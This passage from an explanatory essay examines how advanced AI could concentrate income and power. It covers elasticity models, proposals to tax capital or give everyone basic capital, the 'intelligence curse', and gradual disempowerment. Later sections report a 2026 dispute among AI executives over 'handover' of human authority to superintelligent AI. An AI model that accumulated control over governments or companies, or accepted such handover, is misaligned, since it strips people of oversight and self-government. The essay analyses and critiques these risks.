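| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 149 | 149 | under 1 | 0.5 percent |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 464 | 309 | 155 | 33 percent |
| Well (σ = 2) | 1,600 | 267 | 1,333 | 83 percent |
| Perfectly | 3,400 | 67 | 3,333 | 98 percent |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, workers' pay rises to 2.2 times its earlier level. If it is 2, pay rises to four times its earlier level, but workers' share of output falls from 67 to 17 percent and owners receive forty times as much as before. If machines can replace workers perfectly, pay does not rise at all.

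When machines are poor substitutes for workers, each new machine makes workers scarcer, and employers have to pay more to hire them. Labourers in North Arcot and people along Sweden's Western Line gained mostly this way. If machines are perfect substitutes, an employer who wants more work done can buy another robot instead of raising pay.

The example treats all workers as one group and leaves out land and energy. If demand for land and energy to build and run robots raised their prices, an unchanged wage would buy less.

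How much capital ordinary people own also matters. Imagine that the poorer half of the population receives 30 percent of all wages and 2 percent of all income from capital. It starts with about 21 of the 100 units of total income. With an elasticity of 2, it ends with 107, five times as much, although its share of income falls from 21 to 7 percent. With perfect substitution, the most extreme case, it still ends with 87, and nearly all of the gain comes from its small share of capital. In that case, a family that owns nothing and lives on its wages gains nothing unless it receives a payment.

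### Trammell and Patel's argument

Most economists think the elasticity has been below 1 in the past, and the economist Philip Trammell and Patel agree in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025. They compare capital with oases in a desert. If one owner digs another well, he earns more. If every owner does, water becomes so cheap that they all earn less, and the people who drink it benefit. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies also supports an elasticity below 1, at least for the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40 percent. Trammell and Patel therefore reject Piketty's view that the rich have tended to pull ahead just by accumulating capital.

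They expect him to be right about the future. Once robots can do all the work, including building more robots, extra capital will stay useful however much there is, and nearly all income will go to capital owners. But if the economy still needs people for some important tasks, they expect demand for those people to rise sharply, and the labour share could even increase.

Wealth is already more unequally distributed than income. Trammell and Patel give US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital did equally well, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now. They think it would become even more unequal, because about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is housing, and cheap houses do not help to make robots. For comparison, the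 highest income Gini on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

The gaps could then keep growing, because rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. Suppose one fortune is a hundred times as large as another and grows by 10 percent a year, while the smaller one grows by 8 percent. After fifty years, the larger fortune will be about 250 times the size of the smaller one. Trammell and Patel argue that capital accumulation has limited this process until now by pushing interest rates down and wages up.

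Some of the best investments are open only to a few people. Private firms, whose shares the public cannot buy, accounted for 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19 percent when Trammell and Patel wrote. Founders and early employees have often made new fortunes in such firms. If AI systems started the companies, the owners of those systems would receive those fortunes too.

Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. China grew quickly partly by combining imported machines with workers who had been producing little, and a country full of robots would not need such workers. Oil and minerals would not make up for this soon, since natural resources account for only about 5 percent of the world's income.

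Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be worldwide because owners can build their next factory elsewhere. For example, an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries could respond to a tax increase in one by reinvesting all earnings in the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the other country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years. If capital earns 100 percent, this will take less than a year.

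### Will the labour share fall to zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income considerably, but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. He argues that it could reach 100 percent in two ways. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which humans had an advantage. Or capital could grow forever, which requires the return on new machines always to exceed the cost of wear and obsolescence plus the return savers demand.

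The example with an elasticity of 2 shows how his argument works. An extra unit of capital at first raises annual output by 33 percent of its cost. As capital accumulates, that return falls towards 11 percent but never below it. If machines lose 5 percent of their value a year and savers want 4 percent, investors need a return of 9 percent. They will always get it, so they will keep adding machines and capital's share of income will approach 100 percent. If machines lose 15 percent a year, investors need 19 percent. They will stop adding machines when capital reaches about eight times its starting amount and its share of income is 58 percent.

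Albrecht thinks rapid obsolescence is likely, because the progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's chips and models less valuable. Depreciation of 15 percent would be modest for computer equipment. But his argument is less convincing for the very long run, since obsolescence should slow if progress does.

He also thinks that taxing capital during the transition would hurt workers, and the same example shows why. Suppose machines lose 15 percent of their value a year and the government taxes capital at 3 percent of its value a year. Investors now stop adding capital at about four times the original amount, and workers earn 90 instead of the 107 they would earn without the tax. Even if the government gives them all the revenue, their total income is only 102.

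This result depends on capital reaching a limit. If capital can grow forever, payments from even a small tax will eventually exceed all wages. Albrecht's warning therefore applies best while people still live mainly on their wages, and Trammell and Patel's proposal applies best when they no longer can.

Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion obviously follows from their premises, but he finds the premises unlikely. They assume that people would keep control of AI systems that surpass them at everything, and that the law would protect unlimited fortunes indefinitely. He expects that if AI systems could own property, they would end up with most of the capital.

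### Would people still pay for people?

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, asks in *AI and the Human Condition* whether it would matter who owned the robots "if every material desire is already met". He also doubts that work would disappear. In 1810, 81 percent of American workers were in farming, and two centuries later about 1 percent were, but people found new work that earlier generations could not have imagined. Even if robots could do everything better, he expects people to prefer art, company and entertainment from other people.

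Such preferences would stop machines from being perfect substitutes for workers. Suppose buyers in the last row of the table spent a tenth of output on things they wanted from people. Workers would receive about 340, five times their starting amount, although their share of income would have fallen from 67 to 10 percent. Thompson's argument is therefore a strong reply to the fear that wages would stop rising, but it does little to counter the prediction that owners would receive most of the income.

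Workers would not share equally in those wages either. Thompson gives podcasting as an example of a new job, but most people who publish online earn very little and a few earn a great deal. Nursing and teaching would be better examples, because one person can look after only a limited number of patients or children. People might prefer a human nurse even if a robot were better, but nobody knows how many would pay extra for one.

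The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejects the whole forecast. Its *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* argues that AI companies will have to compete for customers, which will limit their profits, and that car makers, hotels and insurers will pass much of their productivity gains from AI on to customers as lower prices. It also argues that undertakers, plumbers, nurses and chefs will keep their jobs, and that people will spend the money they save on things that create other jobs.

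Competition may well hold down what AI companies earn from their software. It would do less to limit the income of the owners of the data centres, robots and land that the software needs. ITIF's claim about plumbers and nurses is a prediction about robots, and ITIF offers little evidence for it. The claim is persuasive for the next few years but is of little use for predicting what would happen if robots could do those jobs.

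ITIF also argues that replacing half of highly paid professionals with AI would reduce inequality, because there would be fewer high earners and everyone else would pay less for lawyers and consultants. This could narrow gaps between workers, as the spread of schooling did when it made educated people less scarce. But ITIF says that inequality comes mainly from people such as hedge fund managers, and AI would not reduce what they earn from their investments.

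### The labour share and AI companies in 2026

Most of the fall in the American labour share happened before companies used modern AI widely. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that workers outside farming received 53.8 percent of business output in the third quarter of 2025, down from more than 60 percent at the start of the century and the lowest figure since its records began in 1947. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall is due to superstar firms or to accounting. A 2025 study by Minniti and co-authors found that AI development had lowered the labour share in European regions.

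A fall of this size is far from a collapse. If Trammell and Patel are right, the labour share should fall much faster once AI can do most jobs. If it settles at around half of output while AI takes over more tasks, that will be evidence for Albrecht's or ITIF's view.

A fairly small group of people and institutions owns the companies that build AI. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the charitable foundation that oversees it held about 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. Anyone whose pension fund holds Microsoft shares therefore owns a tiny part of OpenAI. OpenAI's later fundraising will have changed these percentages.

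Trammell and Patel pointed out that American savers could not buy shares in Musk's AI company, xAI, through their retirement accounts. That has since changed, because SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and listed its own shares in June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November. But the public could buy in only after early investors had made large gains. Fortune reported that one venture capital firm, Sound Ventures, had turned $435 million into an Anthropic stake worth $7 billion.

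About 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, either directly or through a pension, and about a quarter had no wealth or owed more than they owned. In 2025, according to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of households held nearly 90 percent of all shares and the poorer half about 1 percent. These differences in ownership would matter a great deal if most income stopped coming from work, but little otherwise.

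### Would everyone's rank freeze?

Great wealth need not stay in the same hands. At the end of 2024, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discussed whether it would in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to an essay arguing that AI would make capital matter more than ever and make everyone's rank permanent.

The essay starts from the fact that talent is surprisingly hard to buy. The rocket company Blue Origin is older than SpaceX and was better funded for most of its history, but SpaceX, with its exceptional engineers, far surpassed it. If the best engineers were AI systems that anyone could copy, whoever had the most money could buy the most talent, and people could no longer rise by working or starting a company. If everyone also used equally good AI advisers to invest, every fortune would grow at the same rate and keep its rank. The best case, in the essay's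 words, would resemble "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway".

On Clark's figures for wealth in England, a family would keep about half of its advantage or disadvantage after five generations, and all of it if the essay is right.

Alexander accepts the logic but lists eight reasons why it might not happen. AI might kill everyone or make existing property meaningless. Rich people might have so many children that their fortunes split up, or they might settle different planets from everyone else. He thinks government intervention is the most likely reason. Voters who reject wealth taxes today might feel differently about taxing "immortal unemployed plutocrats".

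He also points out that people who began with little could become very unequal. Suppose everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who saves half of the first payment will have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all will have only the next payment. People alive at the start would eventually be far richer than those born afterwards.

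Trammell and Patel also think the order among the rich could change, because those who save most and take the right amount of risk would overtake others, and a family that spent its fortune could never recover. Their essay is more convincing about the poor, because someone who owns nothing has nothing to invest. Past routes upwards, such as skilled jobs at Norwegian furnaces or places at free secondary schools, would no longer help a poor child if employers did not need people. That child could start investing only with a basic income, as in Alexander's example, or a gift of capital.

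### Basic income, basic capital and taxes

Altman used to favour a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, but in April 2026 he told The Atlantic that he now preferred "collective ownership". His company, OpenAI, had just published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy paper meant as a starting point for discussion. The Decoder reports that the paper warns the gains from AI could "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI". According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, it proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings.

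Norway already has such a fund, built from its oil income. It is worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian, but the government owns it and spends part of the returns on public services. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its own oil fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compared such proposals. They used a general formula for production to work out whether each policy would raise or lower inequality at three levels of automation. They did not simulate an economy or estimate the size of the effects.

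In their model, machines need instructions, which can come from people or AI. If AI remains a tool that people use, human work stays scarce and the labour share recovers after an initial fall. Much the same happens if AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others, though output grows more and inequality may stay high for longer. If AI can do every essential task, instructions become plentiful, and the machines that carry them out, including chips and robots, become scarce instead. Capital's share then approaches 100 percent.

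Income goes to whatever is scarce. In the earlier table, plentiful machines earned little when they were poor substitutes for people. Here machines are scarce relative to instructions. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, and the quantity of machines grows tenfold while the quantity of instructions grows a thousandfold, the machines' share of income rises from a third to 98 percent.

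Growiec and colleagues concluded that each policy would have the following long-run effects. The direction of each effect is the same whether automation is partial or full. In every row except the first, the government pays the money out equally to everyone.

| Policy | Ownership of capital | Income after payments |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital (everyone gets a share of companies) | More equal | More equal |
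| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Unchanged | More equal |
| Sale of permits to build chips and robots | Unchanged | More equal |
| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Somewhat more equal |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat more equal |
| Tax on the use of AI models | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Universal basic capital does best because it changes who owns the machines. Its payments also grow automatically with the economy, while a basic income of $1,000 a month would soon look tiny unless the government kept raising it. Growiec and colleagues warn that people must not be able to sell their shares or acquire other people's. Otherwise those who needed money most would probably sell first, and ownership would become concentrated again.

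A very high tax on capital could make incomes just as equal. But a small group would still own the machines, and would have reason to hide their wealth, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. Selling permits before companies build anything would make evasion harder.

A tax on the use of AI models comes last because Growiec and colleagues expect software to become so plentiful that it earns almost nothing. Like ITIF, they think AI companies may not keep huge profits from their software. But they add that in the short run, while those companies still earn a lot, such a tax could reduce inequality more than a tax on capital. If a few firms managed to keep the best models scarce, the tax could keep working for much longer.

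The ranking also assumes that the government can tax the machines. In a country that imported its AI and robots, much of the income from them would go to foreign owners. Inequality among its citizens might even fall, because few of them would own any of the machines, but the country as a whole would be poorer. A fund that invested in foreign companies would give its citizens some of that income, as Norway's oil fund does now, but a poor country would first need the money to buy the shares.

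## Would abundance make it unimportant who holds power?

Every policy that Growiec and colleagues compared needs a government that is able and willing to make the owners of AI pay. Some people think that with enough abundance even this would matter little. In the strongest form of their claim, redistribution would take so small a share of output that even a fairly selfish elite could make everyone comfortable and hardly notice the cost. Ordinary people would then live far better than they do now, whoever controlled the machines.

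80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that gives career advice, worries that AI could let a small group of people make all the important decisions about the future. Its *Extreme power concentration* discusses a version of the objection that abundance would make this unimportant. It accepts that most people might then live better than the very richest do today, but only "if the powerful chose to allow it". The objection therefore assumes that the people in control would be generous and stay generous, and that everyone else wants only material goods.

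### Would the powerful be generous?

Foreign aid is a useful test because its recipients cannot vote, strike or withhold taxes in the countries that help them. Rich donor governments gave about 0.5 percent of their national income in aid in the early 1960s and 0.33 percent in 2024, although they had become much richer. If the owners of an economy sixteen times as large as today's gave everyone else 0.33 percent of its output, an average person would receive about 5 percent of today's average income. The comparison is harsh, since most people feel more obliged to fellow citizens than to foreigners, but the aid record is evidence that donors don't automatically give a larger share as they get richer.

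Oil states show how much can depend on the ruler. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109.

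Eibl and Hertog think that rulers with oil money decide how much to spend on their people by judging the threats to their own rule. This would explain spending in Oman that looks like generosity. Sultan Qaboos took power there in 1970, during a left-wing rebellion in the south, so he had a strong reason to build clinics. A ruler with no rebellion to fear would not have that reason.

### Would they stay generous?

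In 2025 the United States, the largest donor of foreign aid, closed its main aid agency within months of a change of president. A government would find it harder to stop paying its own citizens, but over a long enough period someone would probably try.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in any decade that the people in charge stop a regular payment to citizens. The chance that it runs for a century without a break is then 35 percent. If citizens have a 50 percent chance of restoring it in each decade after that, they will receive it about 83 percent of the time in the long run. With a 10 percent chance, they will receive it half the time, and if they have no means of restoring it, the first stoppage is permanent. So even if rulers are usually generous, it matters a great deal whether people can make them reverse a decision.

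80,000 Hours expects AI to make such reversals harder, because AI systems might carry on a dictator's policies indefinitely after the dictator dies. Giving everyone shares in the machines would reduce the risk, because a government would have to confiscate property, rather than just cancel a payment, to cut off people's income. Shareholders would still need courts to protect them.

80,000 Hours also lists reasons for optimism. Dictators often torture and censor people to stay in power, and a completely secure ruler would have less need to. Whoever ended up in control might also want to improve the world. But a secure ruler would also face no consequences for cruelty, and 80,000 Hours thinks that people willing to seize power would often have other bad traits.

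### Do people want only material goods?

Millions of migrants have moved to the Gulf states for better pay, although they have little chance of ever voting there. This is some of the best evidence for the claim that people put comfort before power. But most of them can go home if their new country treats them badly. If one small group controlled the most powerful AI everywhere, there might be nowhere better to go.

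Wealth also doesn't exempt people from their rulers' bans. Saudi Arabia was already a rich country when it barred women from driving, and the ban lasted until 2018. A woman there could own a car and pay a man to drive it, but she couldn't drive it herself. Rulers also decide on war, religion, marriage and what people may publish, and even rich people can lose a great deal from these decisions.

Some philosophers object to being in someone else's power even if nothing bad comes of it. Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Others value political power only as protection against bad treatment, so they could accept a ruler who was certain to remain benevolent. But if Inglehart and Welzel are right that people who grow up secure value autonomy more and authority less, abundance would increase the demand for a say in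 decisions, and may make people less willing to accept even such a ruler.

### Why rulers have needed their people

The main argument against relying on goodwill starts from why governments and companies have treated people well. Drago and Laine give two reasons: people bring in money through their work and taxes, and they can threaten the position of those in charge by voting or revolting. A government that relies on income tax gains from schools, roads and fair courts because they make its citizens more productive. Technology companies offered programmers free meals and laundry because they were afraid the programmers would leave.

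Governments have also needed soldiers. After Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle". Soldiers and police can refuse orders. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

AI could weaken each of these forms of leverage. If machines did nearly all the work, most tax would come from the companies that owned them. If machines also did much of the work of police officers and soldiers, fewer people could refuse an order.

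Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and would lose 60 if everyone stopped working, so owners and governments have a strong reason to offer workers a good deal. Now suppose AI raises output to 1,600, and people's work adds only 5 of that. Owners could easily afford the 100 it would cost to give everyone today's average income, but if they refused and everyone stopped working, they would lose only 5. Swedish strikers could demand higher wages partly because employers lost money while their new electric machines stood idle. People in the automated economy would have little of that bargaining power, so their income would have to depend on votes, law or kindness.

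Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries that live on oil or minerals. They think it would be stronger than the resource curse, because oil companies still need some workers and oil eventually runs out. They suggest watching for it in the sources of government revenue. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. If governments in rich countries came to depend on AI companies about as heavily as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, they would have less to gain from educating their citizens.

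If Paglayan is right, governments built many of the first mass school systems because they feared the poor, not because they needed skilled workers. Her evidence supports Drago and Laine's point about threats more than their point about taxes. A government that wanted schools mainly to keep order might prefer automated surveillance if it were cheaper.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose this leverage without anyone setting out to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary competition could be enough. A company that lets AI make decisions about hiring and investment may outperform one that waits for human approval, and a country that automates its administration and defence may outperform one that doesn't. Each step might look sensible, and life might get better for years.

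They call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People would still be rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but would have less and less influence over what the economy produced. They might still vote, but for politicians who relied on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones. Drago and Laine mostly worry that a few people would control the machines. Kulveit and colleagues think even those people could lose control, because anyone who insisted on making decisions personally would fall behind.

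Redistribution might add to the problem. If people lived mainly on payments from the state, they would depend on its money, and it would no longer depend on their taxes. A government could punish protesters by stopping their payments. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that using the state to solve the economic problem makes it even more important that the state answers to its citizens. This is a good argument against treating a basic income as a replacement for political rights, but a weaker one against the income itself, because people with no wages and no payments would have even less influence. An unconditional payment protected by courts would also give officials less leverage than one they could withhold.

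### Voters, courts and pensioners

Some people already have influence without economic leverage. Pensioners do little paid work and can't threaten to strike. Yet since 2011 the British government has raised the basic state pension at least in line with prices every year, and at least in line with average earnings in every year but one. Older people vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid of losing their votes.

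Courts can protect people who don't work, too. In 2010 Germany's constitutional court ruled that parliament had calculated unemployment benefits in a way that violated the right to a dignified minimum standard of living. Parliament recalculated them and raised a single adult's benefit from 359 to 364 euros a month.

Pensioners show that votes can protect a large minority in a country where most people still work. Workers pay for today's pensions, but their parents depend on those pensions and they expect to receive pensions themselves, so pensioners have allies whom the government needs. In a fully automated economy, everyone would live without working, as pensioners do now, and their position might be much weaker because they would have no working allies.

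Norway is a useful test of whether voters can keep control of wealth they didn't produce. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not. This should reassure people in established democracies, though Drago and Laine stress how few countries are as well governed as Norway. Norway is also an imperfect test because most working-age Norwegians still have jobs and pay income tax, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government didn't need its people's work. 80,000 Hours adds that elections every few years might have little effect if AI changed the economy much faster than that.

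### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that theories like that of Kulveit and colleagues describe people as onlookers, because every feedback loop in them makes the problem worse and none leads people to notice and push back. He expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI companies and people who have lost work or autonomy to AI. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and China's Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

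Jedlička's criticism is persuasive about the early stages. People have often organised against new machines, and professionals who lose work to AI may be better at organising than the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. But his examples also show the limits of resistance. The machine-breakers lost, and the American film and television writers who won restrictions on studios' use of AI in 2023 went on strike while studios still needed them. Organising is likely to achieve most before automation has gone very far, so his argument offers little reassurance about a society in which people have waited too long to do it.

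Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. If they are right, employers and governments will need people for longer, and voters will have time to write rules while they still have leverage. Their view is a good reason to expect a slower transition, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on a fast one.

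### Would access to AI spread power?

Cheap AI could also give ordinary people abilities that only companies and governments have had. For example, a tenant could get legal advice as good as the landlord's. 80,000 Hours suggests that competition between AI companies could keep giving everyone access to better models, and that AI could make government more transparent or direct democracy more practical.

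Equal access to a model does not give people equal power. If an AI worker costs $10 a day, a person with $1,000 can buy 100 days of its work and a company with $1 billion can buy 100 million. Access therefore equalises knowledge and advice, as search engines did, more than it equalises the ability to carry out large projects. The best models may not be available to everyone either. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether the companies can safely release some of their most capable models.

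Keeping a dangerous model private may be the right decision, but it means only a small group can use it. 80,000 Hours proposes sharing such models with legislators and independent auditors instead of the public, so that no single organisation has a large advantage.

### The dispute among AI companies

In autumn 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should eventually hand decisions over to AI. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture by Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He said many people in the industry expect AI to take increasing control of governments and companies because they think this is inevitable, not because they agree it would be good. He urged his audience to reject that view, and published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent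 Consensus* (2026).

Some people think it would be good to let a benevolent AI choose humanity's direction while people live comfortably under it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) writes that she often heard this view, known as "handover", after moving to San Francisco. She quotes Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it shared their values, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

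Supporters of handover think it matters who holds power, and they want to give it to an AI they would trust more than human rulers. An AI that reliably wanted what was good for people would remove the worry about whether the powerful would stay generous. But it would be hard to know that an AI wanted this, and Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish it. If supporters trusted the wrong AI, people might have no way to reverse the decision. Handover would also not satisfy people who value governing themselves.

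Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has talked about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI but also thinks people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk, who expects money to stop mattering, has said that humans will become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. In that comparison, people could be well provided for while AI made the decisions.

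Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. According to Castro, he said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished between AI governing people and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Mills adds in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its story.

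Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car, but less so when AI systems complete thousands of tasks inside a tax office or a ministry. Kulveit and colleagues worry about that kind of accumulation. Others doubted Amodei's disavowal of handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

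None of the executives argued that abundance would make control unimportant. Their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do, because executives can praise human control without giving anything up. The phrase "human control" also doesn't specify which humans would have it. An AI that obeyed one company's board or one president would be under human control, but it could still leave everyone else dependent on the goodwill of whoever controlled it.

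### What governments have promised

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the British prime minister's office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI, so the compact may have little legal force at first.

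In the United States, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The promises follow a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Outside auditors could make it harder for a company to hide what its systems do. But neither the American accord nor the British proposal is designed to protect citizens from a government that itself controls powerful AI and no longer needs their work or taxes.
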